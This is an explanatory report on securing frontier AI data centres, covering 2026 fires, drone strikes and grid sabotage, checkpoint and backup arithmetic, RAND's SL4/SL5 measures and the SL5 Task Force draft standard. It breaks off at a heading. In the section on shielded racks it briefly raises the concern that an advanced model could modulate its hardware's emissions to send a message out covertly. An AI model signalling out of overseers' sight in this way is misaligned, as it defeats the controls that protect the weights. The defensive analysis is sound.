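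A fire in May 2026 at a NorthC data centre in Almere, in the Netherlands, led to a power shutdown that cut off customers. According to Techzine's *Fire at Dutch data center has many unintended consequences*, the fire started in the technical plant at the back of the site, which is strictly separated from the data halls. But the fire brigade ordered NorthC to switch off all power, so the backup supplies could not keep the site running. Utrecht University closed for a day, and the outage also affected a transport company, doctors' practices and the Chamber of Commerce. NorthC had biometric entry control, round-the-clock monitoring and a certificate for business continuity, but these did not prevent the outage.

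A battery fire at Global Switch's London data centre in January 2026 did almost no harm. ServerNews' *В аккумуляторной лондонского дата-центра Global Switch случился пожар* reports that the fire probably started when a lead-acid battery failed in a room with 200 of them. The fire stayed within that group of batteries, firefighters put it out in under two hours, and no customer lost service. Global Switch's sites in the area also house the cloud company CoreWeave's cluster of H100 and H200 GPUs, which Global Switch calls the largest in Europe.

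The London facility kept its batteries in a separate room and used a less fire-prone chemistry, while the Daejeon facility kept them next to the servers. An operator can decide how far apart to put batteries and servers when it designs the building. It has less control over what firefighters will demand, so it should agree with the local brigade beforehand on how to cut power to one hall without shutting down the others.

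### How checkpoints limit the loss

Meta's report on Llama 3 shows how much a long training run relies on its checkpoints. During 54 days of training its largest model, the company counted 466 interruptions, including 419 unexpected ones, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused roughly 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. Even so, the cluster spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training.

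Saving often reduces the work lost in each failure, but saving also takes time. A formula that John W. Young published in 1974 gives a good compromise:

T = √(2 × S × M)

T is the time between checkpoints, S is how long each checkpoint pauses the run, and M is the average time between failures. At Meta's failure rate, M is about 11,100 seconds. If each save paused the run for 60 seconds (an illustrative figure), the best interval would be about 19 minutes, and saving and redoing work lost to failures would take up roughly 10 per cent of the time. If the pause were only 10 seconds, the best interval would be about eight minutes and the total loss about 4 per cent. Developers therefore try to copy the checkpoint quickly into ordinary memory, then write it to the drives while training continues.

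If a training run saves its progress every 19 minutes, an average failure would waste about nine and a half minutes of work on 16,384 GPUs, or about 2,600 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $5,000, not counting the time needed to restart.

A fire that destroys the building also destroys the checkpoints in it, so the developer needs copies elsewhere. Because a resumable checkpoint is several times larger than the weights alone, the developer may send one only once a day. It could then lose a day of training, a small part of a 90-day run. It would also need another cluster to continue the run, and a cluster is much harder to replace than the data.

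### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Early on 1 March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) describes dozens of disrupted services, and AWS advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

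AWS said the drones caused structural damage and power loss, and that fighting the fires caused water damage. Daily Tribune's *Amazon site exposed in Middle East conflict* (2026) reports that firefighters at one site ordered the generators shut down, as the fire brigade in Almere would do two months later. It was unclear at the time whether Iran had aimed at the data centres, and an analyst quoted in the article thought it unlikely. By April, however, Iran's armed forces were openly threatening Stargate UAE, the large AI site that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi.

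AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate buildings and power supplies. Customers who keep copies in two zones can normally survive the loss of one. In a war, the same attacker can hit every zone in a region, so the risks to the zones are not independent. If they were independent, and each of three zones had a 1 per cent chance of destruction in a year, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million.

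In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline. On 15 September, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the three UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain was more than the region's redundancy could withstand, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones.

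Most customers had already recovered from backups or by copying data they could still reach, according to AWS's update, quoted in full in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The customers who lost data permanently had no copy outside the damaged area.

### The strikes on Yandex's AI supercomputers

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of Yandex, the Russian internet company that develops the YandexGPT models. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, presented the attacks as a response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*, Russia had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies since 23 September.

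The table combines details from Daily Sabah's *Drone hits data center of Russia's 'Google' in 1st for Ukraine war*, Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*, The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* and CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026).

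| Date in October | Site | Reported size | Effect | AI supercomputers on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo | Tens of thousands of servers | Fire; the whole site shut down | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
| 9 | Kaluga | 63 MW, more than 3,800 racks | Several modules out of operation | None reported |
| 11 | Vladimir | 40–50 MW, up to 2,880 racks | The whole site shut down; damage to nearby substations | Galushkin |

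After the third strike, Yandex told cloud customers that its remaining equipment was unstable and that they should use their disaster-recovery plans (Cybernews, *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline*, 2026). More than 80 services had problems, including the YandexGPT interface.

The extent of the damage to the supercomputers is disputed. They use NVIDIA A100 GPUs, which Russia can't easily replace because of sanctions. On the day of the first strike, Yandex said it could not confirm that the equipment in Sasovo was repairable, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026). The Russian-language outlet T-invariant then claimed that all three machines were out of action, according to a Ukrainian summary, UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026). Yandex cools its servers with outside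 air. According to T-invariant, this drew soot into the racks and caused short circuits, and cleaning the equipment could take up to half a year.

Later that month, Yandex said that the three supercomputers were undamaged, had already been moved to new sites and would soon return to work. Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы* calls this the company's first comment on their condition. Yandex has a commercial and political interest in saying they were undamaged, and it gave no date for restarting them. But if it moved all three within weeks, at least some of the equipment must have been in reasonable condition. No independent inspection has established whether they were damaged.

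T-invariant's explanation is physically plausible, though it may be wrong about these machines. A cooling system that takes in outside air will also take in smoke unless someone closes the dampers quickly. A closed liquid loop avoids most of that problem, but fans still cool some parts of a liquid-cooled server.

An undamaged computer still needs power, and Vladimir's governor said the strikes had hit local substations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* argues that data centres are hard to defend because they are large, can't move and depend on systems that have to work together. Mint's *Decoded* (2026) adds that damage to power or cooling can disable a site while its servers survive. Yandex moved its supercomputers only after the attacks, and moving them puts valuable accelerators and possibly drives on trucks, where they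 are easier to steal.

### Sabotage of the power supply

Saboteurs don't need military force to attack a data centre's electricity supply. On 3 January 2026, arsonists burned through high-voltage cables near a power station in south-west Berlin, leaving about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses without power. A left-wing extremist group claimed responsibility and cited AI's energy demands as one of its reasons. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* (2026) reports that most customers did not get their power back until 7 January. Hospitals kept working on emergency generators. According to CBS News' *Berlin mayor calls left-wing arson attack behind massive power outage terrorism*, technicians had to replace cables buried in frozen ground.

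An attack in the Rhineland on 1 September affected far more generating capacity but caused no blackout. The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* reports that five power-station units with a combined capacity of 4.2 gigawatts went offline. European grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after losing any one line, transformer or generating unit. Police later arrested a man they suspect of using homemade rockets to short-circuit power lines in three German states. Deutsche Welle's *German Police Arrest 48-Year-Old Suspect Over Series Of Power Grid Attacks* reports that letters linked to him gave opposition to fossil fuels as the motive.

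Local cables can matter more to a data centre than the amount of power on the grid. The Rhineland's grid could draw on other sources, while customers in Berlin were cut off from every source. An AI site with two supply lines should keep them well apart, since one fire can burn both cables if they share a trench.

In 2013, gunmen shot at a substation in Metcalf, near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 large transformers. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs cost about $15 million and took almost a month. The police never caught the attackers. A solid wall would have blocked their view of the transformers and stopped many of the bullets, and it would have cost a tiny fraction of the price of an AI campus.

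Although the German saboteurs and the Metcalf gunmen did not attack data centres, their attacks show that one person or a small group can damage the equipment an AI site relies on, often well outside the area its own guards patrol.

### What different kinds of protection cost

| Measure | Cost | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening above ground | Ranges from cheap walls to reinforced buildings | People and equipment, against bullets, fragments and near misses | Outdoor cooling equipment, and anything that takes a direct hit |
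| Burial | More than $2,000 per square foot, according to a bunker seller | Servers and drives | Power lines, air intakes and outdoor cooling |
| Dispersal | Extra land, substations, guards and network links | Part of the computing capacity | Each individual site |
| Air defence | High, and usually a matter for governments | The whole area, including the power supply | Whatever the attackers get past it |
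| Off-site copies | About $50 a month to store 2 terabytes at typical cloud prices | Weights, checkpoints and other data | Buildings and accelerators, and the secrecy of the weights |

Larry Hall, whose company sells space in bunkers, told Jones that building underground in the US costs twice as much as building above ground and takes more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary data centre. At his price, a 100,000-square-foot shelter would cost $200 million before any equipment. Existing bunkers can be cheaper. His company priced a 54,000-square-foot bunker at $45 million, or about $830 per square foot.

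If Hall is right, the extra cost for the 100,000-square-foot building is $100 million. That would buy about 13 Vera Rubin racks at the parts price given earlier, and a large site has thousands of racks. Money may be less of an obstacle than time and heat. A developer won't want to wait an extra year for a building while its accelerators become outdated. A 100 MW data hall still gives off 100 MW of heat underground, so its cooling towers or fans have to stand in the open air, where a drone can hit them. Burial could save the hardware and the data but probably wouldn't keep the site running.

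Spreading computing across several sites limits how much an attacker can destroy at once. The UAE is reconsidering its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering ten square miles, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Four people familiar with the plan said the campus would probably become a network of sites around the country, though Reuters could not determine how this would affect the cost. But G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is progressing as planned.

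Spreading one training run over several sites makes it harder to synchronise the GPUs. A signal takes half a millisecond to travel through 100 kilometres of fibre, while GPUs in the same hall exchange data in millionths of a second. Developers can arrange the work so that distant sites exchange results less often. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. But every new site needs its own fence, guards and encryption keys, and losing any site may still interrupt the run.

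UAE officials are considering interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete, and may put facilities with military data inside mountains, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. Concrete helps protect against fragments, and jamming can disrupt drones that rely on a radio link or satellite navigation, but neither reliably stops a missile.

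Even very good interceptors can let a drone through. Suppose a defence system stops 95 per cent of drones, and an attacker sends 20 at one data centre. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 per cent. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed to have shot down 479 drones during the night of the Vladimir strike, but enough got through to shut the site.

Companies can't easily defend their own facilities against drones, because most countries don't let them shoot down aircraft. *Drones are the next big security challenge for critical infrastructure* (Swisher, 2026) describes a proposed US rule that would let certain facilities ask for limits on nearby drone flights. Swisher works for SkySafe, which sells drone tracking. The flight limits would make a suspicious drone easier to recognise, but an attacker would ignore them.

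### How many copies are enough?

Off-site copies are by far the cheapest protection on the list, and the only one that would have helped AWS's customers keep their data whatever happened to the buildings. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist Jones also interviewed, recommends keeping the copies in a different region, even though transferring data there costs more. A developer that lost a site would still have its model, but might wait months or years for new accelerators and a building to put them in.

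Each extra copy of a model's weights also gives thieves another place to steal them from. As an invented example, suppose every site has a 1 per cent chance of destruction each year and a 1 per cent chance that someone steals its copy, and that all these events are independent.

| Copies at separate sites | Chance of losing every copy in a year | Chance that someone steals at least one |
|---|---|---|
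| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 3% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |

A second copy greatly reduces the risk of loss. Copies beyond the third reduce it little further, but each one adds to the risk of theft. The copies should be far enough apart that one war, flood or grid failure can't affect them all. A developer should also count the copies it makes for other reasons, since a model that already runs in several countries may need no extra backup of its weights, only of its latest checkpoint.

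Encrypting the copies and storing the key elsewhere reduces the risk of theft, but the key then needs its own backups. If a fire destroys the only key, the developer can't read the surviving copies.

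## What would a facility built to resist a state look like?

A building that could keep a determined state away from model weights would resemble an intelligence agency's offices more than a commercial data centre. It would have no windows, its walls would block radio signals, and nobody would work in it alone. In the IFP essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. The published designs differ mainly in how much work such a facility would do.

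### RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5

RAND's 2024 report lists physical measures for each security level. The lists are cumulative, so an SL5 site also needs every measure listed for SL4.

| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | Guards and electronic systems on every route in, at all times | Several armed guards at all times |
| Entry | Nobody gets in alone or in a pair without further approval | Nobody works on the system alone, whatever their rank |
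| Devices | No phones, laptops or USB sticks in or near the protected area | Frequent inspections for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables |
| Eavesdropping | A separate room, with no view through a window and no thin shared walls | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret US intelligence |
| Outgoing data | Network connections limited to, for example, 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year | An isolated network, with at most 50 gigabytes a month leaving by any route |
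| Independent layers of defence | Four | Eight |

A layer counts as independent if it would still hold after all the others failed. RAND also recommends bodyguards for senior staff and people who handle sensitive material, because a state that can't get into the building may threaten someone who can.

The limits on outgoing data are very strict. A yearly limit of five per cent of the 2-terabyte model from the earlier examples is 100 gigabytes, or an average of about 25 kilobits per second. At that rate, a thief who used the whole connection would need 20 years to send the model. But the connection could carry only about 800 tokens of text a second, enough for 16 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each.

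The SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month includes data carried out on drives and paper. At that rate, a thief would need 40 months to take the model out of the building, or ten months if they first compressed it to half a byte per parameter. RAND also wants any item used to carry data out to hold no more than a hundredth of the weights, which is 20 gigabytes for this model, and suggests optical discs. A thief would need more than 400 ordinary DVDs to hold the whole model.

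A company can't serve the public from a completely isolated network, so RAND proposed keeping the weights inside a device, similar to a hardware security module, that could run and fine-tune the model but couldn't output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. It wanted the enclosure to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic devices, but that standard has only four levels, so it is unclear how strong the enclosure should be.

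### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force published a much more detailed design in March 2026, as version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of public research. This is RAND's OC5, but the Task Force's goals go beyond protecting the weights and include keeping research methods secret and preventing sabotage. The Task Force thanks security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, though this doesn't mean that they endorse every requirement.

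The Task Force mainly has in mind a developer whose models can almost do AI research by themselves. Such a developer could gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept the lost sales from disconnecting that model from the internet.

Under the draft, everything connected to the protected network must be in a Red Zone. Red Zones follow part of ICD 705, the construction rules for SCIFs, the rooms and buildings where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. How much of ICD 705 applies depends on whether the developer is worried only about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen research.

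The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form an enclosure with no gaps, even around pipes and cables. The soundproofing must keep people outside from understanding even loud speech. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must not open or let radio signals out. Thiergart and colleagues also ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones, since a hacked phone could record a conversation or photograph a screen. Special power equipment keeps the building's electricity use from revealing what the computers are doing.

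Guards have to respond to an alarm within five minutes if secrets are in the open, or within 15 if staff have locked them in approved safes. Staff can't lock a running cluster in a safe, so the five-minute limit is the relevant one for a data hall. In the earlier burglary example, guards who responded in five minutes instead of eight would arrive with a minute to spare, even if only the data-hall door had an alarm.

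Every entrance has a mantrap vestibule, as at many commercial sites. Two people who have passed the highest of five levels of vetting must be present at all times. Covering one hall this way takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time staff.

Thiergart and colleagues reserve the highest vetting level for people who look after the weights, and everyone else needs a constant escort in Red Zones. This could be a serious problem because Red Zones also include offices where researchers use the protected network. A developer with 200 researchers in such an office would have to vet them all as if they looked after the weights, or find enough people to escort them. The rule would be more practical if it covered only the rooms that hold the weights.

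### The weight enclave

The weights stay in a separate part of the network called a Weight Enclave, which must fit inside one facility. Only programs the developer has tested and signed can run there. Researchers can't write and try out code inside the enclave, so they do most experiments on the wider protected network.

Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a speed, because the right limit depends on the size of the model. To save capacity, they suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before the answers leave the enclave. The limit works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave, and the Task Force says developers need other controls if it isn't. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted drives.

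The measures cover each other's gaps:

| Measure | What it is for | What other measures have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed walls and alarms | Detecting and delaying intruders | People with permission to enter |
| Vestibules | Admitting only people who have proved their identity | Dishonest staff |
| Two vetted people | Preventing one person from tampering or copying alone | Two people working together |
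| Shielded racks (100 dB) | Blocking radio signals from the machines | Data that leaves by cable or on a drive |
| Tamper-protected accelerators | Detecting someone who opens a chip, and possibly wiping it | Malicious software |
| Signed programs only | Keeping malicious software away from the weights | Flaws in approved programs |
| Limit on outgoing data | Making a network theft too slow, even if the attacker controls the software | Drives that people carry out |
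| Encrypted drives | Making a lost or stolen drive useless | Someone who also has the key |

Suppose a state finds a flaw in an approved program and takes control of a server in the enclave. It can read the weights, but the limit on outgoing data keeps it from sending them out quickly, so it needs someone to carry them out on a drive. That person has to get past a colleague and then the guards. Without the limit, the state could steal the weights remotely.

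The racks are shielded even though they stand in a shielded building. The rack shielding provides a second barrier if a door fails to seal, and keeps a device hidden elsewhere in the Red Zone from picking up the racks' signals. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model could vary its machine's emissions to send out a message.

The draft's construction rules are mainly about entry, eavesdropping and emanations. A building that met them would still be vulnerable to the drone strikes described earlier.

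### Why the slow measures come first

Version 0.1 concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. A developer can change its password rules in a week, but it can't easily build a shielded enclosure around a hall full of running racks. Chipmakers have to add security features before they send a design to the factory, so a developer that waits until it needs protected accelerators will be years too late.

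The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 is unlikely to arrive before AI research is automated if developers stay on their current path.

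### A building that only runs models

In 2024, RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed SL5 facilities that it says developers could build now with proven technology. The newer design is more achievable because its facilities only do inference, which means running a model that is already trained.

The design divides the system into parts with tightly controlled connections, so that an attacker who breaks into one part doesn't automatically reach the others. The data diodes described earlier let traffic flow in only one direction. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but an attacker who finds a flaw in its software could change its rules. According to *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026), a diode avoids this because its hardware cannot send data back.

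A system that can't send information out keeps its secrets even if an attacker controls its software, and one that takes nothing in from less trusted systems can't be corrupted by them. An inference site can't have both guarantees, because it has to receive questions and send answers. Separate diodes for questions and answers make an attack harder, but malicious software could still hide small pieces of the weights in the answers, so the outgoing link still needs a strict limit.

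RAND also recommends formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component meets its specification for every possible input. Testing can't establish this. A component with a 64-bit input has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying a billion of them every second would take almost 600 years. Proofs become much harder as a component gets more complicated, so RAND wants simple parts with few features. A proof doesn't cover mistakes in the specification. It also doesn't stop someone from drilling into the chip, so the site still needs to restrict physical access.

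Limited connections, fixed software and few visitors suit a site that runs a finished model. The weights don't change, the questions and answers are short, and the 2-terabyte model fits in one server. Training the same model might take thousands of servers, with researchers changing the code and technicians replacing parts every day. Even for inference, RAND recommends the design only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions would be too inconvenient for most customers.

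A facility of this design can protect a model only after the model arrives. If the developer trained it in an ordinary data centre, a state might already have a copy. Nevo suggests using these secure facilities as emergency shelters for models that turn out to need protection after training. The developer would then have to find and erase every other copy, including old checkpoints and backups.

### Can a company vet people well enough?

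The US government can vet staff in ways that companies can't. Its investigators can search intelligence records, and applicants who lie on the clearance form, the SF-86, commit a federal crime. The government can also use lie detectors, which federal law prevents most private employers from doing.

Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of the SF-86, with interviews of applicants and their references for the two highest levels. The company would repeat the checks every 13 months at the highest level and every 18 at the lowest, monitor its staff, and restrict what some of them can do after they leave. The Task Force considers this the best a company can do without government help, but isn't sure it is good enough.

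Vetting staff probably isn't enough against the attacker the Task Force assumes, because an intelligence agency could invent a convincing past for a recruit or threaten an honest employee's relatives. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies may need help from their country's security agencies to stop state attackers.

Government clearances don't solve the problem either. RAND's examples of successful spies include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba for about 16 years while working as a US military intelligence analyst, and Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years while at the FBI. Clearances are also generally open only to US citizens, and AI companies employ many researchers who aren't.

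Reducing the number of people with access may help more than vetting them further. Suppose one employee in 500 secretly works for a foreign state. A group of 100 would have an 18 per cent chance of including at least one such person, while a group of 20 would have a 4 per cent chance. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how far to reduce access. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or impractical.

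Colleagues can also notice problems that a background check misses. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of cases where employees were convicted of taking information. In almost 40 per cent of them, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

### Do the accelerators exist?

Current commercial accelerators don't meet the draft's requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the server's processor to isolate its memory and check its code, and that chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. This matters because processors are vulnerable to the cheap attacks described earlier. The Task Force wants accelerators that protect themselves even when an attacker controls the rest of the server.

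Current chips also can't stop an attacker from stealing data by combining several approved operations, each harmless on its own. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising approaches. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, lets the accelerator control its own memory without trusting the processor, and its firmware attests to the sequence of tasks as a whole. Alternatively, developers could run only larger blocks of code that they have checked as a whole. This wouldn't require the chipmakers' help, but it might make the developers' software harder to write.

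Tamper protection may be the hardest part. A hardware security module can surround its electronics with a fine mesh of wires and erase its keys if someone cuts one. An accelerator uses far more power and needs many fast data connections, so its mesh would have to let both coolant and those connections through. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what AI security needed most. A tamper-proof module for model weights came eighth on the list of things still to develop.

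Until such hardware is available, the building has to provide the protection that the chips lack. Shielded racks, guards and the two-person rule can keep attackers away from a chip, but they don't help if two vetted employees work together or if someone altered the chip before delivery.

### Can training span several sites?

Training a model at several sites would be very difficult if large amounts of data had to be moved by road. In a common setup, each site works on different data, and the sites exchange corrections to the model after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, those corrections take up 2 terabytes at 2 bytes each. If a step takes 20 seconds, a 90-day run requires about 390,000 exchanges, while a courier making one delivery a day could complete only 90.

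The delay is a bigger problem than the amount of data. Copying 2 terabytes takes about half an hour at each end, as in the earlier example, so with a four-hour drive the whole transfer takes about five hours. That averages almost 900 megabits per second, but the accelerators can't sit idle for five hours after every 20-second step.

Sites can work for longer between exchanges. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers trained language models on eight groups of machines that exchanged results only every 500 steps, with little or no loss of quality. But their models had at most 400 million parameters, and with daily deliveries each site in this example would have to complete 4,320 steps between exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, might work with daily deliveries, but they call this speculative.

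Daily deliveries would also expose the encrypted drives to theft on the road. A fast network link between enclaves would avoid the trips, but it would also give an attacker a fast way to send out the weights.

The draft does allow encrypted links between other parts of the protected network. Each link needs at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even this would be safe over long distances. The simplest solution is to train at one very large site, but then a single fire or drone strike could stop the whole run.

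### What would it cost?

Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, but he doesn't separate the cost of security from that of an ordinary data centre. At the parts price given earlier, $20 billion would buy about 2,600 Vera Rubin racks, so computing equipment alone could account for much of the total. A developer deciding whether to aim for SL5 needs to know the extra cost of shielding, guards and vetted staff, but can't work it out from his figure.

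How much the security would slow research is just as uncertain. RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some thought that limits on outgoing data would barely affect legitimate work, while others expected severe harm and little benefit.

The ban on trying out code inside the enclave could especially hinder researchers who study a model's internal workings. They might change a program 20 times in an afternoon. If each version had to wait a day for testing and approval, the same work would take almost three weeks. The delay matters less for a finished program that runs unchanged for months.

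Breakdowns would last longer too. At SL5, RAND wants staff to follow the security rules even when the system is down, so a technician could not connect an outside laptop to find a fault. RAND also rules out any backup way to recover a lost key, which removes a route a spy could exploit but makes the loss of a key permanent.

### Build now, or not at all?

The best argument for starting now is that developers are already building large sites, and shielding and separate zones will be harder to add once those sites are full of racks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* treats planning and construction decisions as part of a data centre's security, and warns of theft and sabotage if governments don't act.

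Nevo argues that governments need to pay for part of this because a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose preparing a site for SL5 costs an extra $1 billion, and a theft would cost the developer $20 billion and everyone else $80 billion. The work would save the developer money only if it reduced the chance of theft by more than 5 percentage points, but society as a whole would benefit from any reduction above 1 point. Competition makes the problem worse, since a company that slows down for security may fall behind one that doesn't.

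Sceptics can point out that states have broken into guarded, isolated facilities before. Iran kept the control systems at its Natanz uranium-enrichment plant off the internet, but the Stuxnet malware still reached them and damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. Press reports cited by RAND attribute the attack to the US and Israel, with help from a mole recruited by Dutch intelligence. Several US intelligence agencies already work in SCIFs (secure facilities for handling classified intelligence), yet RAND lists them among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches.

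A sealed building does little to protect training methods, which researchers carry in their heads, and a rival state that learns those methods may not need the weights. A developer that wants to sell its best model widely also has to keep copies outside the facility's isolated network, where they are easier to steal.

These are good reasons to doubt that any facility could keep out a state indefinitely, but a facility can still be worthwhile if it makes theft slow, expensive and risky. Even the most capable states can run only a few operations that take years and cost up to $1 billion. The same defences would also stop many weaker attackers.

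A small inference site is a more sensible first step than a full training campus because it would cost far less and doesn't depend on solving how to train at several sites. Nevo recommends government-backed pilots of this kind before any full-scale construction. He also wants the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command to attack important AI systems every quarter, using break-ins and insiders' passwords as well as hacking. If they kept getting into the pilot site, the government would have good reason to change the design before spending tens of billions on a larger site.

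## What do laws, standards and developers' own policies require?

No law requires an AI developer to build anything like the sealed facilities in the SL5 designs. Existing rules mostly let developers decide how much security is enough, and some require only a public description of it. Ordinary data-centre standards are more specific about doors and cameras, but they were written to protect ordinary business data.

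### What an ordinary certificate covers

ISO 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security. Its current version lists 93 security measures, and 14 of them are physical, such as controlling who enters, monitoring the premises and disposing of equipment safely. A company assesses its own risks, chooses the measures it needs and justifies leaving out the rest. An outside auditor checks that the company has a working system for making and carrying out these decisions. The certificate doesn't show that the site's doors would delay an intruder long enough for guards to arrive.

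SOC 2, which is more common in the US, is an auditor's report rather than a certificate. The auditor compares a company's controls with general criteria, including one that only authorised people can enter its facilities. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Companies normally show these reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential.

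Auditors also work from samples. Suppose 2 per cent of the badges at a site open doors that their holders have no reason to use, and the auditor checks 25 badges at random. The chance of finding at least one bad badge is 1 − 0.98<sup>25</sup>, or about 40 per cent. That may be good enough for finding careless administration, but it can easily miss the one badge that a spy needs.

EN 50600, a European standard for data-centre buildings, sorts areas into four protection classes, from those open to the public to those that only named employees with a specific need may enter. It places the stricter areas inside the less strict ones. It also covers fire protection, power and cooling. The standard applies to the building rather than the data, so a training cluster could meet it and still have unencrypted checkpoints on its drives.

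### Gaps for AI training

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the most widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. The standards include ISO 27001, SOC 2 and several NIST documents. The paper concludes that they work well in the environments they were designed for, but that training clusters differ in ways they don't address.

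Ordinary standards give too little guidance on who may read a checkpoint or how to detect changes to it. They treat a backup mainly as a way to recover from a failure, but a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Another gap concerns the network that administrators use to control servers remotely. An attacker who takes over this network could affect the whole cluster, so the think tank wants operators to isolate it and protect it as strictly as their most sensitive systems.

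Monitoring is difficult too. Companies usually inspect data as it enters or leaves the building, but most of a cluster's traffic travels between accelerators, too fast for ordinary inspection tools. Stopping a 100,000-GPU cluster for a day to investigate a suspected break-in would waste $4.8 million of computing time at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, so an operator may be tempted to let a suspicious run continue.

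The foundation also finds that data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against emanations outside classified work. For example, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes a control against electromagnetic leakage. NIST leaves that control out of even its baseline for high-impact systems, so an operator can meet the baseline without shielding anything.

The foundation proposes starting from that baseline and writing an overlay, a set of additions and changes for one kind of system. NIST has already written one for scientific supercomputers. An overlay is quicker to write than a new standard, and auditors already know the underlying controls. But somebody still has to decide which attackers it should protect against, since shielding is worth paying for if the attacker is a state but not if it's a burglar.

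IAPS, which drew on 21 experts, instead proposes a dedicated standard for AI data centres. It would start with current best practice and later add levels strong enough to resist state attackers. Governments could then require a given level when they buy AI services or approve chip exports, and companies could use the standard to reassure insurers and investors. The two proposals are compatible, since an overlay could serve as the baseline.

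IAPS also wants governments to pay for research on neglected problems, such as side-channel attacks on AI chips, and to help move the supply of key components out of China. Finally, it proposes that AI companies and governments share information about security incidents and near misses. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right, but a company without access to intelligence would struggle to rule out a foreign government's involvement.

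### NIST's draft for AI data centres

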